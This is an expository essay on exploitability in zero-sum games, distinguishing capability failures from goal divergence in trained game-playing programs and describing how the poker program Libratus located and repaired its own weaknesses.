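# Exploitability as an explanation of why game-playing agents fail

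## Zero-sum games, equilibrium and two ways to fail

In game theory, exploitability measures how far a player in a two-player game falls short of the result that perfect play would guarantee, when the opponent knows exactly how that player plays and takes full advantage of it. Researchers who build programs for poker and similar games use it to grade them, because the lower a program's exploitability, the less any opponent can win from it. The measure also suggests that such programs lose because their play leaves openings. On that explanation, a loss looks like a lack of skill, and there seems to be no need to ask what the program's goal was. Whether this explains every failure depends on exactly what exploitability measures.

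### Strategies and best responses

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Chess and Go are zero-sum, and so is two-player poker if nobody takes a fee from the pot. Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. A win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
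| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

One table is enough, since the other player's payoff is the same number with the sign reversed.

A strategy is a full rule for choosing moves, possibly at random, in every situation. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) traces the idea to von Neumann's 1928 paper on the theory of games, which treated a strategy as a complete plan with a decision ready for every situation. A long game can then be analyzed as a single choice, in which each player picks a plan without knowing the other's and the plans determine the result. Where chance is involved, as in the deal of the cards, von Neumann replaced the payoff with its expected value, the average over all possible chance outcomes. A hand of poker therefore has the same form as rock-paper-scissors, but with a far larger table of payoffs. Machine-learning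 researchers call a trained program's strategy its policy, the rule that turns what the program observes into probabilities of moves.

The function u(x, y) gives the first player's average payoff when that player uses strategy x and the opponent uses strategy y. A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given fixed opponent. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent who, over 100 rounds, plays rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times. If these frequencies are the opponent's real strategy, scissors earns 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 a round on average, paper earns 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, and rock loses 0.45, so scissors is the best response. Mixing in some paper would not help, because a mixture earns a weighted average of the three payoffs, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

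### Equilibrium and the value of a game

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium if each player must settle on a single gesture. *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) describes the cycle that prevents one, in which the best reply to rock is paper, the best reply to paper is scissors, and the best reply to scissors is rock. The game does have an equilibrium when the players may randomise. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium once random mixtures count as strategies.

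In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each gesture with probability 1/3. Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. On average, an opponent who always plays rock scores s − p, one who always plays paper scores r − s, and one who always plays scissors scores p − r. These three scores add up to zero, so unless r, p and s are equal, at least one is positive and the opponent has a reply that wins on average. The losing player would then do better to switch to the even mix, which scores 0 on average against every reply, so the original pair of strategies was not an equilibrium.

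The same example shows what von Neumann proved. Suppose that one player must announce a strategy and the other may then choose a reply. If the players are limited to single gestures, whoever announces loses 1 and whoever replies wins 1, so everything hangs on who speaks first. If they may announce a mixture instead (the probabilities, not the gesture that chance will pick), the announcer can name the even mix and lose nothing. The advantage of replying has vanished. By the minimax theorem the same happens in every finite two-player zero-sum game. The best average payoff that the first player can guarantee, even with the strategy out in the open, equals the lowest average payoff to which the opponent can hold the first player. In symbols:

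max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v

On the left, the first player looks for the strategy x whose worst case is least bad. On the right, the opponent looks for the strategy y that leaves the first player the smallest best case. It is easy to show that the left side never exceeds the right, but proving that the two are equal is hard, and Kjeldsen's reconstruction of von Neumann's argument takes several pages.

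The common number v is the value of the game, the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee. The opponent can likewise guarantee −v. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0. Other games favour one player, and Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, interpret a positive value as a structural advantage for the first player. A disadvantaged player who loses exactly |v| on average has therefore not played badly.

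Two further facts make the value v a fixed standard. Nash pointed out that all equilibria of a two-person zero-sum game give the players the same average payoffs, which need not hold in other games. Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable in two-person zero-sum games. As *Student of Games* (2021) sets out, if one player takes a strategy from one equilibrium and the opponent takes a strategy from another, the pair is also an equilibrium. A player can therefore judge a strategy against v without asking which equilibrium the opponent expects, whereas in bargaining or coordination games that can matter a great deal.

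### The exploitability of a strategy

The exploitability of a strategy x is the value of the game minus what x earns against an opponent who plays a best response to it:

exploitability of x = v − min_y u(x, y)

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, start from this shortfall for each player. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, instead measure how much a best-responding adversary wins beyond its own game value. The two amounts are equal in a zero-sum game.

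A player who always chooses rock loses every round to paper, the best response. The player earns −1, so the exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1, the highest possible in this game. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper half the time, scissors averages 0 because it beats paper as often as it loses to rock. Paper is the best response because it beats rock half the time and draws otherwise, earning 1/2 on average, so the exploitability is 1/2. Against an even mix of all three moves, every response averages 0, so the exploitability is 0. The opponent with the record of 25, 60 and 15 has an exploitability of 0.35, which is the average scissors earns against it.

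Exploitability is never negative, because no strategy can guarantee more than v, and it is zero exactly for the equilibrium strategies. It does not depend on which opponents the player has faced. A player who always plays rock and has faced only opponents who always play scissors has won every game but still has an exploitability of 1.

A strategy chosen for its worst case can win less against a weak opponent. Against a player who always plays rock, the even mix only breaks even, while always playing paper would win every round. Li and Huang describe this difference as value that equilibrium play forfeits against a flawed opponent, and Kjeldsen mentions the old complaint that the minimax solution is too defensive. Exploitability does not measure these forfeited winnings. But a player who leaves the even mix to collect them becomes more exploitable, because always playing paper is as open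 to attack as always playing rock.

Several authors, including Timbers and colleagues, describe exploitability as the distance from a Nash equilibrium. The phrase is convenient but loose, because exploitability is an amount of payoff. Doubling the stakes of rock-paper-scissors would double the exploitability of always playing rock, but the strategy's move probabilities would be just as far from an equal mix of moves as before. "Distance from equilibrium" better describes the gap between a strategy's move probabilities and those of the nearest equilibrium strategy.

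Published figures also need care because papers define exploitability differently. The definition above scores one strategy, but many papers score a pair, one strategy for each seat, and add up or average what each player could gain by switching to a best response. Timbers and colleagues call the sum NashConv and use "exploitability" for the sum divided by the number of players. Rudolph and colleagues also take the average, which they interpret as the expected winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays each seat half the time. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) uses "exploitability" for the undivided sum. For example, if one player always plays rock and the other plays the even mix, the same pair of strategies has a sum of 1 and an average of 1/2. Poker results also have their own units, and *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which reproduces results from several earlier papers,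 had to convert them all to one definition before comparing them.

When the shortfalls of both players are added, the value of the game, v, enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels, so a researcher can compute the total for a pair without knowing v. The researcher still needs each player's best response, and finding one exactly takes a lot of computation because it means going through the whole tree of possible play. Timbers and colleagues put two-player Texas hold'em poker with fixed bet sizes at roughly 10^14 decision points, where the computation is barely feasible. They put the no-limit form at around 10^160 and Go at about 10^170, where it is hopeless.

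In such games, researchers can freeze the program under test and train an exploiter, an opponent built to beat that one program. Because the program is frozen, the exploiter faces an ordinary problem of learning in a fixed environment. Whatever it wins beyond the game's value for its side is a lower bound on the program's exploitability, since a best response would win at least as much. For the poker program Libratus or the Go program KataGo, a low figure may mean that the program is sound, or only that nobody has yet found the right opponent.

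### A missed mate and a gift

Exploitability measures the size of a shortfall but not the reason for it, and people ordinarily distinguish sharply between reasons. Suppose a beginner at chess can checkmate in one move but doesn't see it, pushes a pawn instead and loses. This is a capability failure, which means that the player aims at the specified objective but does badly on it through lack of knowledge, computation or available moves. The specified objective is the payoff that the rules, or for a program the training process, assign to outcomes. The rules of chess rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, and the beginner wanted to win.

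A parent playing a seven-year-old from the same position might see the mate but push the same pawn to let the child win. This is goal divergence, which means doing badly on the specified objective, or being indifferent to it, because the agent competently pursues something else. Losing without the child noticing takes some skill, and the parent may be a strong player. Lessons would help the beginner win, but they would only make the parent better at losing unnoticed.

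The beginner's game and the parent's game could be identical move for move. If both players followed the same strategy throughout, their exploitability would also be identical, because it depends only on the strategy, the payoffs and the value of the game, and not on what the player wants. But players with the same exploitability can fail for different reasons, so what they want may still be part of the explanation.

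The parent is an easy case because the other goal clearly comes from outside the game. The rules of chess award the win for checkmate, but the parent cares more about the child's afternoon. If the payoffs reflected what the parent cares about, both players would gain from the same result, and the game would no longer be zero-sum. A program would most obviously get a wrong goal from its designers. If they trained a chess program to capture as many pieces as possible, it might chase pawns and get checkmated, and the fault would lie in the payoff they wrote down.

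Now suppose the designers specified the objective correctly. Training assigns 1 to a win and −1 to a loss, as the rules do, and nothing rewards the program for losing on purpose, as an adult might when playing a child. The program still loses games that it could have won. Are all of these losses failures of capability, such as missing a checkmate, or can there be goal divergence even when the objective is correctly specified?

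## The argument that every weakness is a shortfall of ability

One answer is that all of these losses are failures of capability. Every two-player zero-sum game has a strategy that guarantees the value of the game, so a program that gets less must have failed to find that strategy or to carry it out. Researchers who build programs for such games mostly work as if this were true. They estimate how much an opponent could win and treat the result as a defect to repair with more computation or better training. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built Libratus, define exploitability by expected losses, without reference to what the player wants. Tseng et al. (2025), who study Go programs under attack, say that one reason to expect robust play in Go is that the game is zero-sum, so a program need not give up strength in ordinary games to resist attack.

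Neither paper claims that every weakness is a lack of ability. The argument below is reconstructed from this kind of practice and is not any particular author's stated view.

1. The rules fix the objective. Every finished game has a payoff, and a strategy is good or bad according to the average payoff it earns.
2. Each player can guarantee the value of the game without knowing what the opponent wants.
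3. Equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, so good play needs no coordination with the opponent.
4. Against any opponent at all, a player's expected loss beyond the value is at most the exploitability of the player's strategy.
5. So nothing that is bad by the specified objective escapes the measure.

### Why the premises hold

Premise 2 states the minimax theorem from one player's side. Some strategy has a worst case of exactly v, and a player can work out that strategy from the payoffs alone. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that maximin, the rule of choosing the strategy with the best worst case, requires knowing only one's own payoffs. Equilibrium reasoning in general also requires knowing enough about the opponent's payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing each move with equal probability breaks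 even on average whether the opponent is trying to win, trying to lose or choosing at random.

"Can guarantee" means only that such a strategy exists. In no-limit poker, nobody can compute one exactly. This is consistent with the account, because a player who lacks the computation to find the strategy has a shortfall of ability.

For premise 3, take two equilibria, (x, y) and (x′, y′). Since x is a best response to y, and y′ is the opponent's best response to x′,

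u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′).

Swapping the two equilibria gives u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y). Together, the two chains imply that all four payoffs are equal. The crossed pair (x, y′) is therefore also an equilibrium. The first player cannot gain by leaving x, because x earns as much against y′ as x′ does, and no strategy earns more. The opponent cannot gain by leaving y′, because y′ holds x to the same payoff as y does, and no strategy holds x to less.

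The proof and the claim both fail without the zero-sum assumption. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) describes a game in which two players each choose a or b, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Both choosing a is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing b. If one player has learned a and the other has learned b, each is following an equilibrium strategy, but both get 0. Either could have guaranteed an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin. In a game like this, a bad result may come from mismatched conventions rather than either player's incompetence. Premise 3 rules out that explanation for zero-sum games.

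Premise 4 takes one line. Whatever strategy y the opponent uses, u(x, y) is at least the minimum of u(x, ·) over all the opponent's strategies, so

v − u(x, y) ≤ v − min_y′ u(x, y′) = exploitability of x.

The bound holds whatever the opponent's motives. If the player draws each gesture independently from the same mixture, the bound also holds in every round even when the opponent adapts, so the expected loss over n rounds is at most n times the exploitability. The bound applies only to expected loss, and bad luck can make the actual loss larger.

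Premise 5 follows if "bad" means "worse than the game's value", but not if "bad" also covers the winnings that equilibrium play gives up against a weak opponent, which exploitability does not measure. A defender of the account can accept the narrower meaning, since the failures in question are mostly games that a program should not have lost.

### The missing premise about aims

The five premises support the claim that exploitability includes every expected loss beyond the game's value. But the account depends on the stronger claim that lack of ability causes every such loss, and none of the premises is about causes. The parent and the beginner at the chessboard could have the same exploitability for different reasons.

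The gap is easy to miss because "objective" has two meanings. In premise 1 it means the standard by which the rules score a result, which chess has whether or not the players care about it. In everyday speech, a player's objective is what the player is trying to achieve. Someone who confuses the two will think premise 1 establishes what the player wants, which leaves lack of ability as the only explanation for a weakness.

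Suppose a player wants the highest payoff it can guarantee, can work out a strategy that guarantees v, and can carry that strategy out. Then the player will not fall short of v. If a player does fall short, at least one of the three conditions must be false. When the player could not work out the strategy or could not carry it out, the failure is one of capability. When the player did not want the payoff in the first place, it is goal divergence. To get from "this player fell short" to "this player lacked ability", the account therefore needs a sixth premise:

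6. The agent aims at the specified objective.

Game theorists often openly assume something like this about the players their theory describes. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) introduces equilibria as a way to predict or prescribe outcomes among rational agents who "want to maximize their payoffs". That is a reasonable starting point for a theory of rational players. But to explain why a trained program failed, we also need to ask whether it was trying to maximize its payoff, which this assumption takes for granted.

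Economists also distinguish between what people want and how they try to get it. Hargreaves Heap and Seven ask whether people who see the world as zero-sum harm themselves by using maximin in every interaction. They study people who have ordinary preferences but use a different rule to act on them. They exclude people who care about being ahead of the other player, because those people have different preferences and may be pursuing them rationally. A program that plays badly could likewise have a poor method of getting the specified payoff or a good method of getting something else.

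The best-known guarantee for self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, does not show that a program rewarded only for winning ends up aiming to win, so it does not establish premise 6. As MacQueen and Wright explain, self-play that reaches a Nash equilibrium in a two-player constant-sum game (one where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total) yields a strategy that secures the game's value against any later opponent. A program with a shortfall has not reached an equilibrium, so the guarantee does not apply to it, and the reason training stopped short is still open. Training may have had too little computation to get there, or it may have produced a program that competently pursues something that merely went along with winning in the games it played against itself. Both this second possibility and premise 6 need evidence before anyone should believe them of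 a particular program.

A defender might instead make premise 6 true by definition and say that, for the purposes of game theory, every player counts as aiming at the payoffs in the table. The conclusion then cannot be false, but it doesn't explain anything, because "lack of ability" now means only "scores below the value". Even the parent who lets the child win lacks ability in this sense. If premise 6 is a factual claim about the agent, the conclusion is interesting and could be false.

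Even with premise 6 in place, a player can be exploitable without lacking ability. A player who aims to win and believes that the opponent always chooses rock will always choose paper, a strategy with an exploitability of 1. If the belief is right, the player wins every round. If the opponent switches to scissors, the player loses, and one can fairly attribute the loss to missing knowledge about the opponent, which counts as a capability failure. The account is therefore safer as a claim about actual losses than as a claim about exploitability.

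### Playing differently and losing more

The argument's premises concern payoffs, and a strategy can look very different from every equilibrium strategy while giving up almost no payoff. If an equilibrium strategy bluffs with some hand a third of the time and a program never bluffs with it, the program may seem to be making a mistake, but that difference alone doesn't show that it gives up much.

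Matching pennies is the simplest example. Two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player wins a stake c, and otherwise the first player loses c. The value is 0, and the only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. Suppose the first player shows heads with probability p. Against an opponent who always shows heads, the average payoff is cp − c(1 − p) = c(2p − 1). Against one who always shows tails, it is −c(2p − 1). The opponent picks whichever is worse for the first player, so

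exploitability = c|2p − 1|, and distance from equilibrium = |p − 1/2|.

| Stake c | Probability of heads p | Distance from equilibrium | Exploitability per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 2 |

At a stake of 0.01, a player who always shows heads is as far from equilibrium as this game allows, yet loses only 0.01 a round to the best possible opponent. At a stake of 100, a player who is off by one percentage point can lose 200 times as much. If the unit is a dollar, someone who would gladly pay two cents a round to show heads is not making a mistake at the 0.01 stake. Whether a player is stubborn or has never thought about the opponent's reply can't be inferred from either the distance from equilibrium or the size of the loss.

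Some recent papers still loosely call exploitability a "distance", including *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) and *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025). Su, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2025) distinguish exploitability from distance to equilibrium in *Breaking 1/ε Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games*. They call an approximation weak if the players have little incentive to switch strategies, and strong if the strategies themselves are close to an equilibrium.

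### How far apart the two can be

One might object that the pennies example only changes the units, and that the difference would disappear if everyone scaled payoffs to run from 0 to 1.

*Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2024) gives a three-by-three game that shows it would not. Two players each pick a number from 1 to 3. If the numbers match, the second player pays the first γ for a match on 1, 2γ for 2, and 1 for 3, where γ is a small positive number. Otherwise, no money changes hands. The second player therefore has to be very careful to avoid 3 but can be relaxed about 1 and 2. In the only equilibrium, both players choose 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions 2 : 1 : 2γ, and the value of the game is 2γ/(3 + 2γ).

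When γ = 0.001, the first player should pick 3 about once in 1,500 rounds. If the player picks it every time, the opponent can avoid it and hold the player to 0, while the value of the game is about 0.00067. The exploitability is therefore only about 0.00067, although the strategy gives probability 1 to a move that hardly ever occurs in equilibrium. The payoffs already run from 0 to 1, so rescaling them would not remove this mismatch, and a smaller γ can make it as extreme as one likes.

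For any one finite zero-sum game, though, there is a limit. Some constant K, which depends on the game but not on the strategy, satisfies

distance of x from equilibrium ≤ K × exploitability of x

for every strategy x. Here the distance is to the nearest equilibrium strategy, in case there are several. Anagnostides and Sandholm state the bound for a pair of strategies and trace it at least as far back as work by Paul Tseng in 1995. Fixing the opponent at an equilibrium strategy gives the version for one player. In matching pennies K is 1/(2c), which is 50 at a stake of 0.01. In the number-picking game with γ = 0.001 it is at least about 1,500. The bound also covers games in which the players move in turn and have hidden information, poker included, because *Efficient Learning in Polyhedral Games via Best Response Oracles* (2023) gives the underlying condition for every game of that kind as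 well as for games written as a single table.

Against a fixed strategy x, the opponent always has a best response that involves no randomising, and a finite game has finitely many responses of this kind. Each one gives the first player a payoff that is linear in the probabilities in x. Exploitability is the value of the game minus the lowest of these payoffs, so its graph is a valley with flat sides and the equilibrium strategies along the floor. Every side rises from the floor at some positive rate. Since there are finitely many sides, one of these rates is the smallest, and K is one divided by that rate.

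A valley with a rounded floor has no such constant. Su and colleagues give the example of x^4, which is smallest at 0. Its height is 0.0001 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.00000001 at a distance of 0.01, so the height shrinks far faster than the distance. They study quantum zero-sum games, in which the set of strategies has a curved boundary. For these games they prove the proportional bound under an extra condition on the equilibrium. Without that condition, they prove a weaker bound that involves a power of the distance.

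Knowing that K exists does little to help diagnose a particular program, because K may be enormous. Anagnostides and Sandholm prove that if every payoff in the table receives a small random disturbance, then with high probability K is at most polynomial in the size of the table and the inverse of the disturbance. Very large values of K therefore depend on the exact payoffs, and small random changes usually remove them. But the payoffs of poker and Go come from fixed rules, not random noise, so the theorem does not rule out a very large K in those games.

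A program that plays almost like an equilibrium can lose only a little. A lemma in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) shows that, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a player's loss beyond the game's value is at most the sum of the absolute differences between its move probabilities and those of an equilibrium strategy. The reverse inference is much less safe, because a program that can lose only a little may still play nothing like an equilibrium.

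Outside two-player zero-sum games, the link is weaker still. A set of strategies is an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by switching alone. Etessami and Yannakakis describe it as "almost at equilibrium, rather than being near an equilibrium", and compare it to a physical system that is only slightly off balance but far from its resting point. With three or more players, the average payoff multiplies the probabilities of several opponents together, so the graph of what a player could gain by switching is curved and can be extremely flat. Repeated multiplication can produce tiny numbers. Squaring 1/2 ten times, for example, gives a number below 10^(−308). Etessami and Yannakakis show that in some three-player games with a single equilibrium, ε can be so small that writing it down takes exponentially more digits than describing the game, yet an ε-equilibrium can still give some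 move a probability near 1 where the true equilibrium gives it a probability near 0. In any one game, the distance shrinks to zero as ε does, but in games like these, ε would have to be too small to measure before it showed that the strategies were close to equilibrium.

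## How Libratus found and closed its own weaknesses

It is hard to check whether most programs aim at their specified objective, but it is easy with Libratus because the payoff appears explicitly in the calculations behind every move. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus at Carnegie Mellon University to play heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips. Each player holds two private cards, and up to five shared cards are dealt face up over four rounds of betting.

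Heads-up no-limit poker is far too large to solve exactly, so Libratus approximates a solution. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm describe the program's three parts. The first computes a rough strategy for the whole game before play begins, the second works out a finer strategy for the rest of a hand while the hand is in progress, and the third extends the rough strategy overnight. Each part leaves something out, and an opponent can win chips by exploiting these gaps.

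### A rough strategy for the whole game

Before play, Libratus calculates a strategy from the rules, the payoffs in chips and a simplified version of the game. The simplified game allows only a few bet sizes, mostly simple fractions or multiples of the pot that earlier strong programs had often used. It also groups similar hands, and the strategy is the same for every hand in a group. The first two betting rounds have no grouping. On the third, 55 million possible card combinations are reduced to 2.5 million groups, and on the fourth, 2.4 billion are reduced to 1.25 million. Brown and Sandholm report in *Libratus*, a short description of the program, that these steps cut the game from about 10^161 decision points to about 10^12. Researchers call the approximate solution of such a simplified game a blueprint.

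A program that groups hands together plays them all the same way, so it loses chips when they should be played differently. For example, a king-high flush beats a queen-high flush, and against some bets a player should call with the first and fold the second.

Because the simplified game allows only certain bet sizes, an opponent can bet an amount it lacks. The program usually rounds such a bet to a nearby size and responds to that. Treating $101 as $100 does almost no harm, but rounding across a larger gap can lose chips. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips on the last betting round and the program's hand will win 35 per cent of the time. Calling a bet of 100 earns 0.35 × 200 − 0.65 × 100 = 5 chips on average, so the program should call. Calling a bet of 150 earns 0.35 × 250 − 0.65 × 150 = −10, so it should fold. If the program rounds 150 down to 100, it will call anyway, and an opponent who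 notices can exploit the mistake repeatedly.

### Regret minimisation

Libratus solves the simplified game by regret minimisation, in which a program plays simulated hands against itself and shifts towards the actions that would have won more. For each action at each decision point, it keeps a running total called the regret. After a simulated hand, it adds what the action would have won minus what the current mix of actions won on average. Under the most common rule, regret matching, the program then chooses actions in proportion to their regret and gives no probability to those with negative regret.

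The table follows one decision point through two simulated hands with invented payoffs, counted in chips from that point on.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chips returned, first hand | 0 | 60 | −30 |
| Regret after first hand | −10 | 50 | −40 |
| New probability | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chips returned, second hand | 0 | −40 | 50 |
| Regret after second hand | 30 | 50 | 50 |
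| New probability | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

In the first hand, the even mix returns 10 chips on average, so the regret for calling rises by 50 and the regret for the other two actions falls. The program then always calls. In the second hand, calling returns −40, so folding would have been 40 chips better and raising 90 chips better. Adding these to the earlier totals gives regrets of 30 for folding, 50 for calling and 50 for raising, and the program starts to mix its actions.

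Regret also has an exact connection with exploitability. Suppose that, over all the simulated hands, neither player could have earned more than ε extra per hand by using one fixed strategy throughout. Let x̄ and ȳ be the players' average strategies over the run, and let ū be the first player's average payoff. Then

max_x u(x, ȳ) ≤ ū + ε, and min_y u(x̄, y) ≥ ū − ε.

The value of the game, v, cannot exceed the left side of the first inequality, because the first player can always get at least v against any fixed ȳ. So v ≤ ū + ε, and

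exploitability of x̄ = v − min_y u(x̄, y) ≤ 2ε.

This argument concerns regret for whole strategies, and a poker game has far too many of those to list. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) explains that if the regrets at the individual decision points are small, the regret for the whole game must be small too. This makes the method practical, because a program can store one number per action at each decision point and still reduce the total regret.

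The bound shrinks towards zero only as the number of simulated hands grows, and every run has to stop after a finite number. Brown and Sandholm used about 6 million core hours (one core hour is one processor core running for an hour) to compute the blueprint. The program mostly skipped actions with very negative regret, which made it about three times as fast. Even so, some actions probably kept a small probability only because the run ended too soon.

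Finishing the run would not have removed the effect of grouping, since the guarantee covers only the simplified game. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, measured that effect in a two-round version of hold'em small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. For each sequence of bets, the second round has about 1.29 million situations that a player can tell apart. With 200 groups, the blueprint's exploitability was 283.7 mbb/hand (thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets, per hand). It fell to 165.2 with 2,000 groups and 41.4 with 30,000.

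### Why part of a hand cannot be solved alone

Libratus follows its blueprint only early in a hand. When play reaches the third betting round, or earlier if no more betting is possible, Libratus sets up a subgame covering everything that can still happen given the bets so far and the cards on the table, and solves it without grouping any hands.

A chess program can search from the current position and ignore positions that never arose. Brown and Sandholm use a small game called Coin Toss to show that this doesn't work in poker. A coin lands heads or tails, and only the first player sees it. That player can either sell the coin, gaining 50 cents on average if it is heads and losing 50 cents if it is tails, or play on. If the first player plays on, the second player guesses how the coin landed, winning a dollar from the first player if the guess is right and paying the first player a dollar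 if it is wrong.

If the second player guesses heads with probability q, playing on earns the first player 1 − 2q with heads and 2q − 1 with tails. Selling is at least as good in both cases only if 1 − 2q is at most 0.5 and 2q − 1 is at most −0.5, so q must be exactly 1/4. If the two selling prices are swapped, q must be 3/4 even though the guessing itself hasn't changed, so the right way to guess depends on what the opponent could have earned by selling.

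Earlier poker programs dealt with this by assuming that the opponent had followed the blueprint up to that point. In Brown and Sandholm's example, the blueprint has the first player play on with three quarters of heads and half of tails. The second player then faces heads 60 per cent of the time, and the best reply is to guess heads every time. But the first player can instead sell every heads and play on with every tails, which earns 75 cents on average in a game whose value is 0. The blueprint's crude guessing strategy could have lost at most 50 cents. Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe subgame solving, because the new strategy can be more exploitable than the one it replaces.

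Safe subgame solving makes no such assumption about the opponent. For every hand the opponent might hold, the program uses the blueprint to estimate what that hand is worth in the subgame. In the calculation, the opponent may take that amount or enter the subgame. The program compares the two for each hand and looks for the strategy that does best in the worst case. In Coin Toss, with correct estimates of 0.5 for heads and −0.5 for tails, it finds q = 1/4.

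Errors in the estimates can make the result more exploitable, but a theorem in the *Science* paper on Libratus bounds this effect. The bound is relative to the least exploitable strategy reachable by changing play only inside the subgames. If every estimate of what an opponent's hand is worth against that strategy is off by at most D, safe solving produces a strategy whose exploitability is at most 2D higher than that strategy's.

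In Coin Toss, suppose the estimate for heads is 0.7 when it should be 0.5, so D is 0.2. The program then guesses heads too rarely, with probability 0.2. With heads, the first player can earn 60 cents by playing on, compared with 50 cents by selling. With tails, selling is still the best choice. The first player therefore gains 5 cents on average, well below the 40 cents that the theorem allows.

Safe solving relies on estimated values, which are easier to get right than strategies because errors in a strategy can produce smaller errors in the estimated value of the game. Brown and Sandholm solved a simplified version of the two-round game that was 0.02 per cent of the original's size. A best-responding opponent could beat the resulting strategies by 112 mbb/hand in one seat and 21 in the other. Yet the estimate of the second player's advantage from the simplified game was 35 mbb/hand, close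 to the true figure of about 37.

Nobody can use the theorem to calculate Libratus's exploitability in the full game, because D is unknown there. The theorem also requires the program to find the exact best strategy in the subgame. Brown and Sandholm guarantee this only if the subgame has no simplifications, but Libratus's subgames still had a limited list of bet sizes. When Libratus first reached the third round of a hand, it used unsafe solving once, because that often works well and needs less preparation, and then used the safe method for the rest of the hand.

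### What the small games showed

To see how much these methods helped, Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability exactly in three smaller forms of hold'em. Both players could use only two bet sizes, so neither had to round a bet. The program solved a subgame once, when it reached the last betting round.

| Exploitability in mbb/hand | Blueprint only | Unsafe solving | Safe solving |
|---|---|---|---|
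| Small two-round game | 91.3 | 5.51 | 22.6 |
| Large two-round game | 41.3 | 397 | 9.84 |
| Three-round game | 346 | 79.3 | 72.6 |

Safe solving cut exploitability by a factor of more than four in every game. Unsafe solving did better still in the small two-round game but made the large one almost ten times worse. (For the small game, *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving* prints values a tenth as large, so the ratios in that row are more trustworthy than the amounts.)

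In the large two-round game, unsafe solving lowered exploitability from 165.2 to 38.2 when the blueprint used 2,000 groups of hands. With 30,000 groups, the blueprint was much better to begin with, but unsafe solving raised its exploitability from 41.4 to 396.8. So a better blueprint and more computation do not always produce a less exploitable player. The extra computation has to go into a problem whose solution remains hard to exploit when the opponent changes strategy.

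A separate experiment isolated the effect of rounding bet sizes. The opponent could bet half the pot, three quarters of it or all of it, but the program's simplified game had no three-quarter bet. Neither side grouped any hands. When the program rounded the missing bet to a nearby size, using the best rounding method then available, its exploitability was 1,465 mbb/hand. When it instead solved a new subgame containing the actual bet, exploitability fell to 119 mbb/hand. Unsafe solving did nearly as well here, at 148.

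From the third round on, Libratus solved a new subgame after every bet by the opponent, a technique Brown and Sandholm call nested subgame solving. This meant it never had to round the opponent's bet sizes in those rounds. It also scaled its own bets by a random amount of up to 8% in each new hand, so its opponents had to adjust to unfamiliar sizes.

### Repairs overnight

Libratus still rounded bets in the first two betting rounds, where it mostly followed the blueprint. The blueprint listed many bet sizes for those rounds, so the errors were small. But rounding a bet early in a hand also distorts the estimated values of later subgames, and safe solving depends on those estimates.

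The overnight part of the program dealt with these gaps. It took the bet sizes that the human opponents had used in the first betting round that day and ranked them by how often the players had used each one and how far it was from the nearest size in the blueprint. It then computed strategies for the top three, about as many as the supercomputer could handle in 24 hours, and added those that had converged enough by morning.

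Libratus used its record of the opponents' bets mainly to decide which of its own gaps to fill first. A better answer to an unusual bet helps against anyone who makes that bet. The program could have used the same record to exploit the opponents' mistakes, but *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (Spice, 2017) reports Sandholm's objection that doing so leaves a program open to attack.

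The ranking did not depend on whether a bet had won the humans any money. Brown and Sandholm knew in advance that rounding bets creates weaknesses, and that a larger gap between a bet and the size it is rounded to is likely to create a larger weakness. The program could therefore look for weak points without first losing to them. This requires a list of what the program leaves out.

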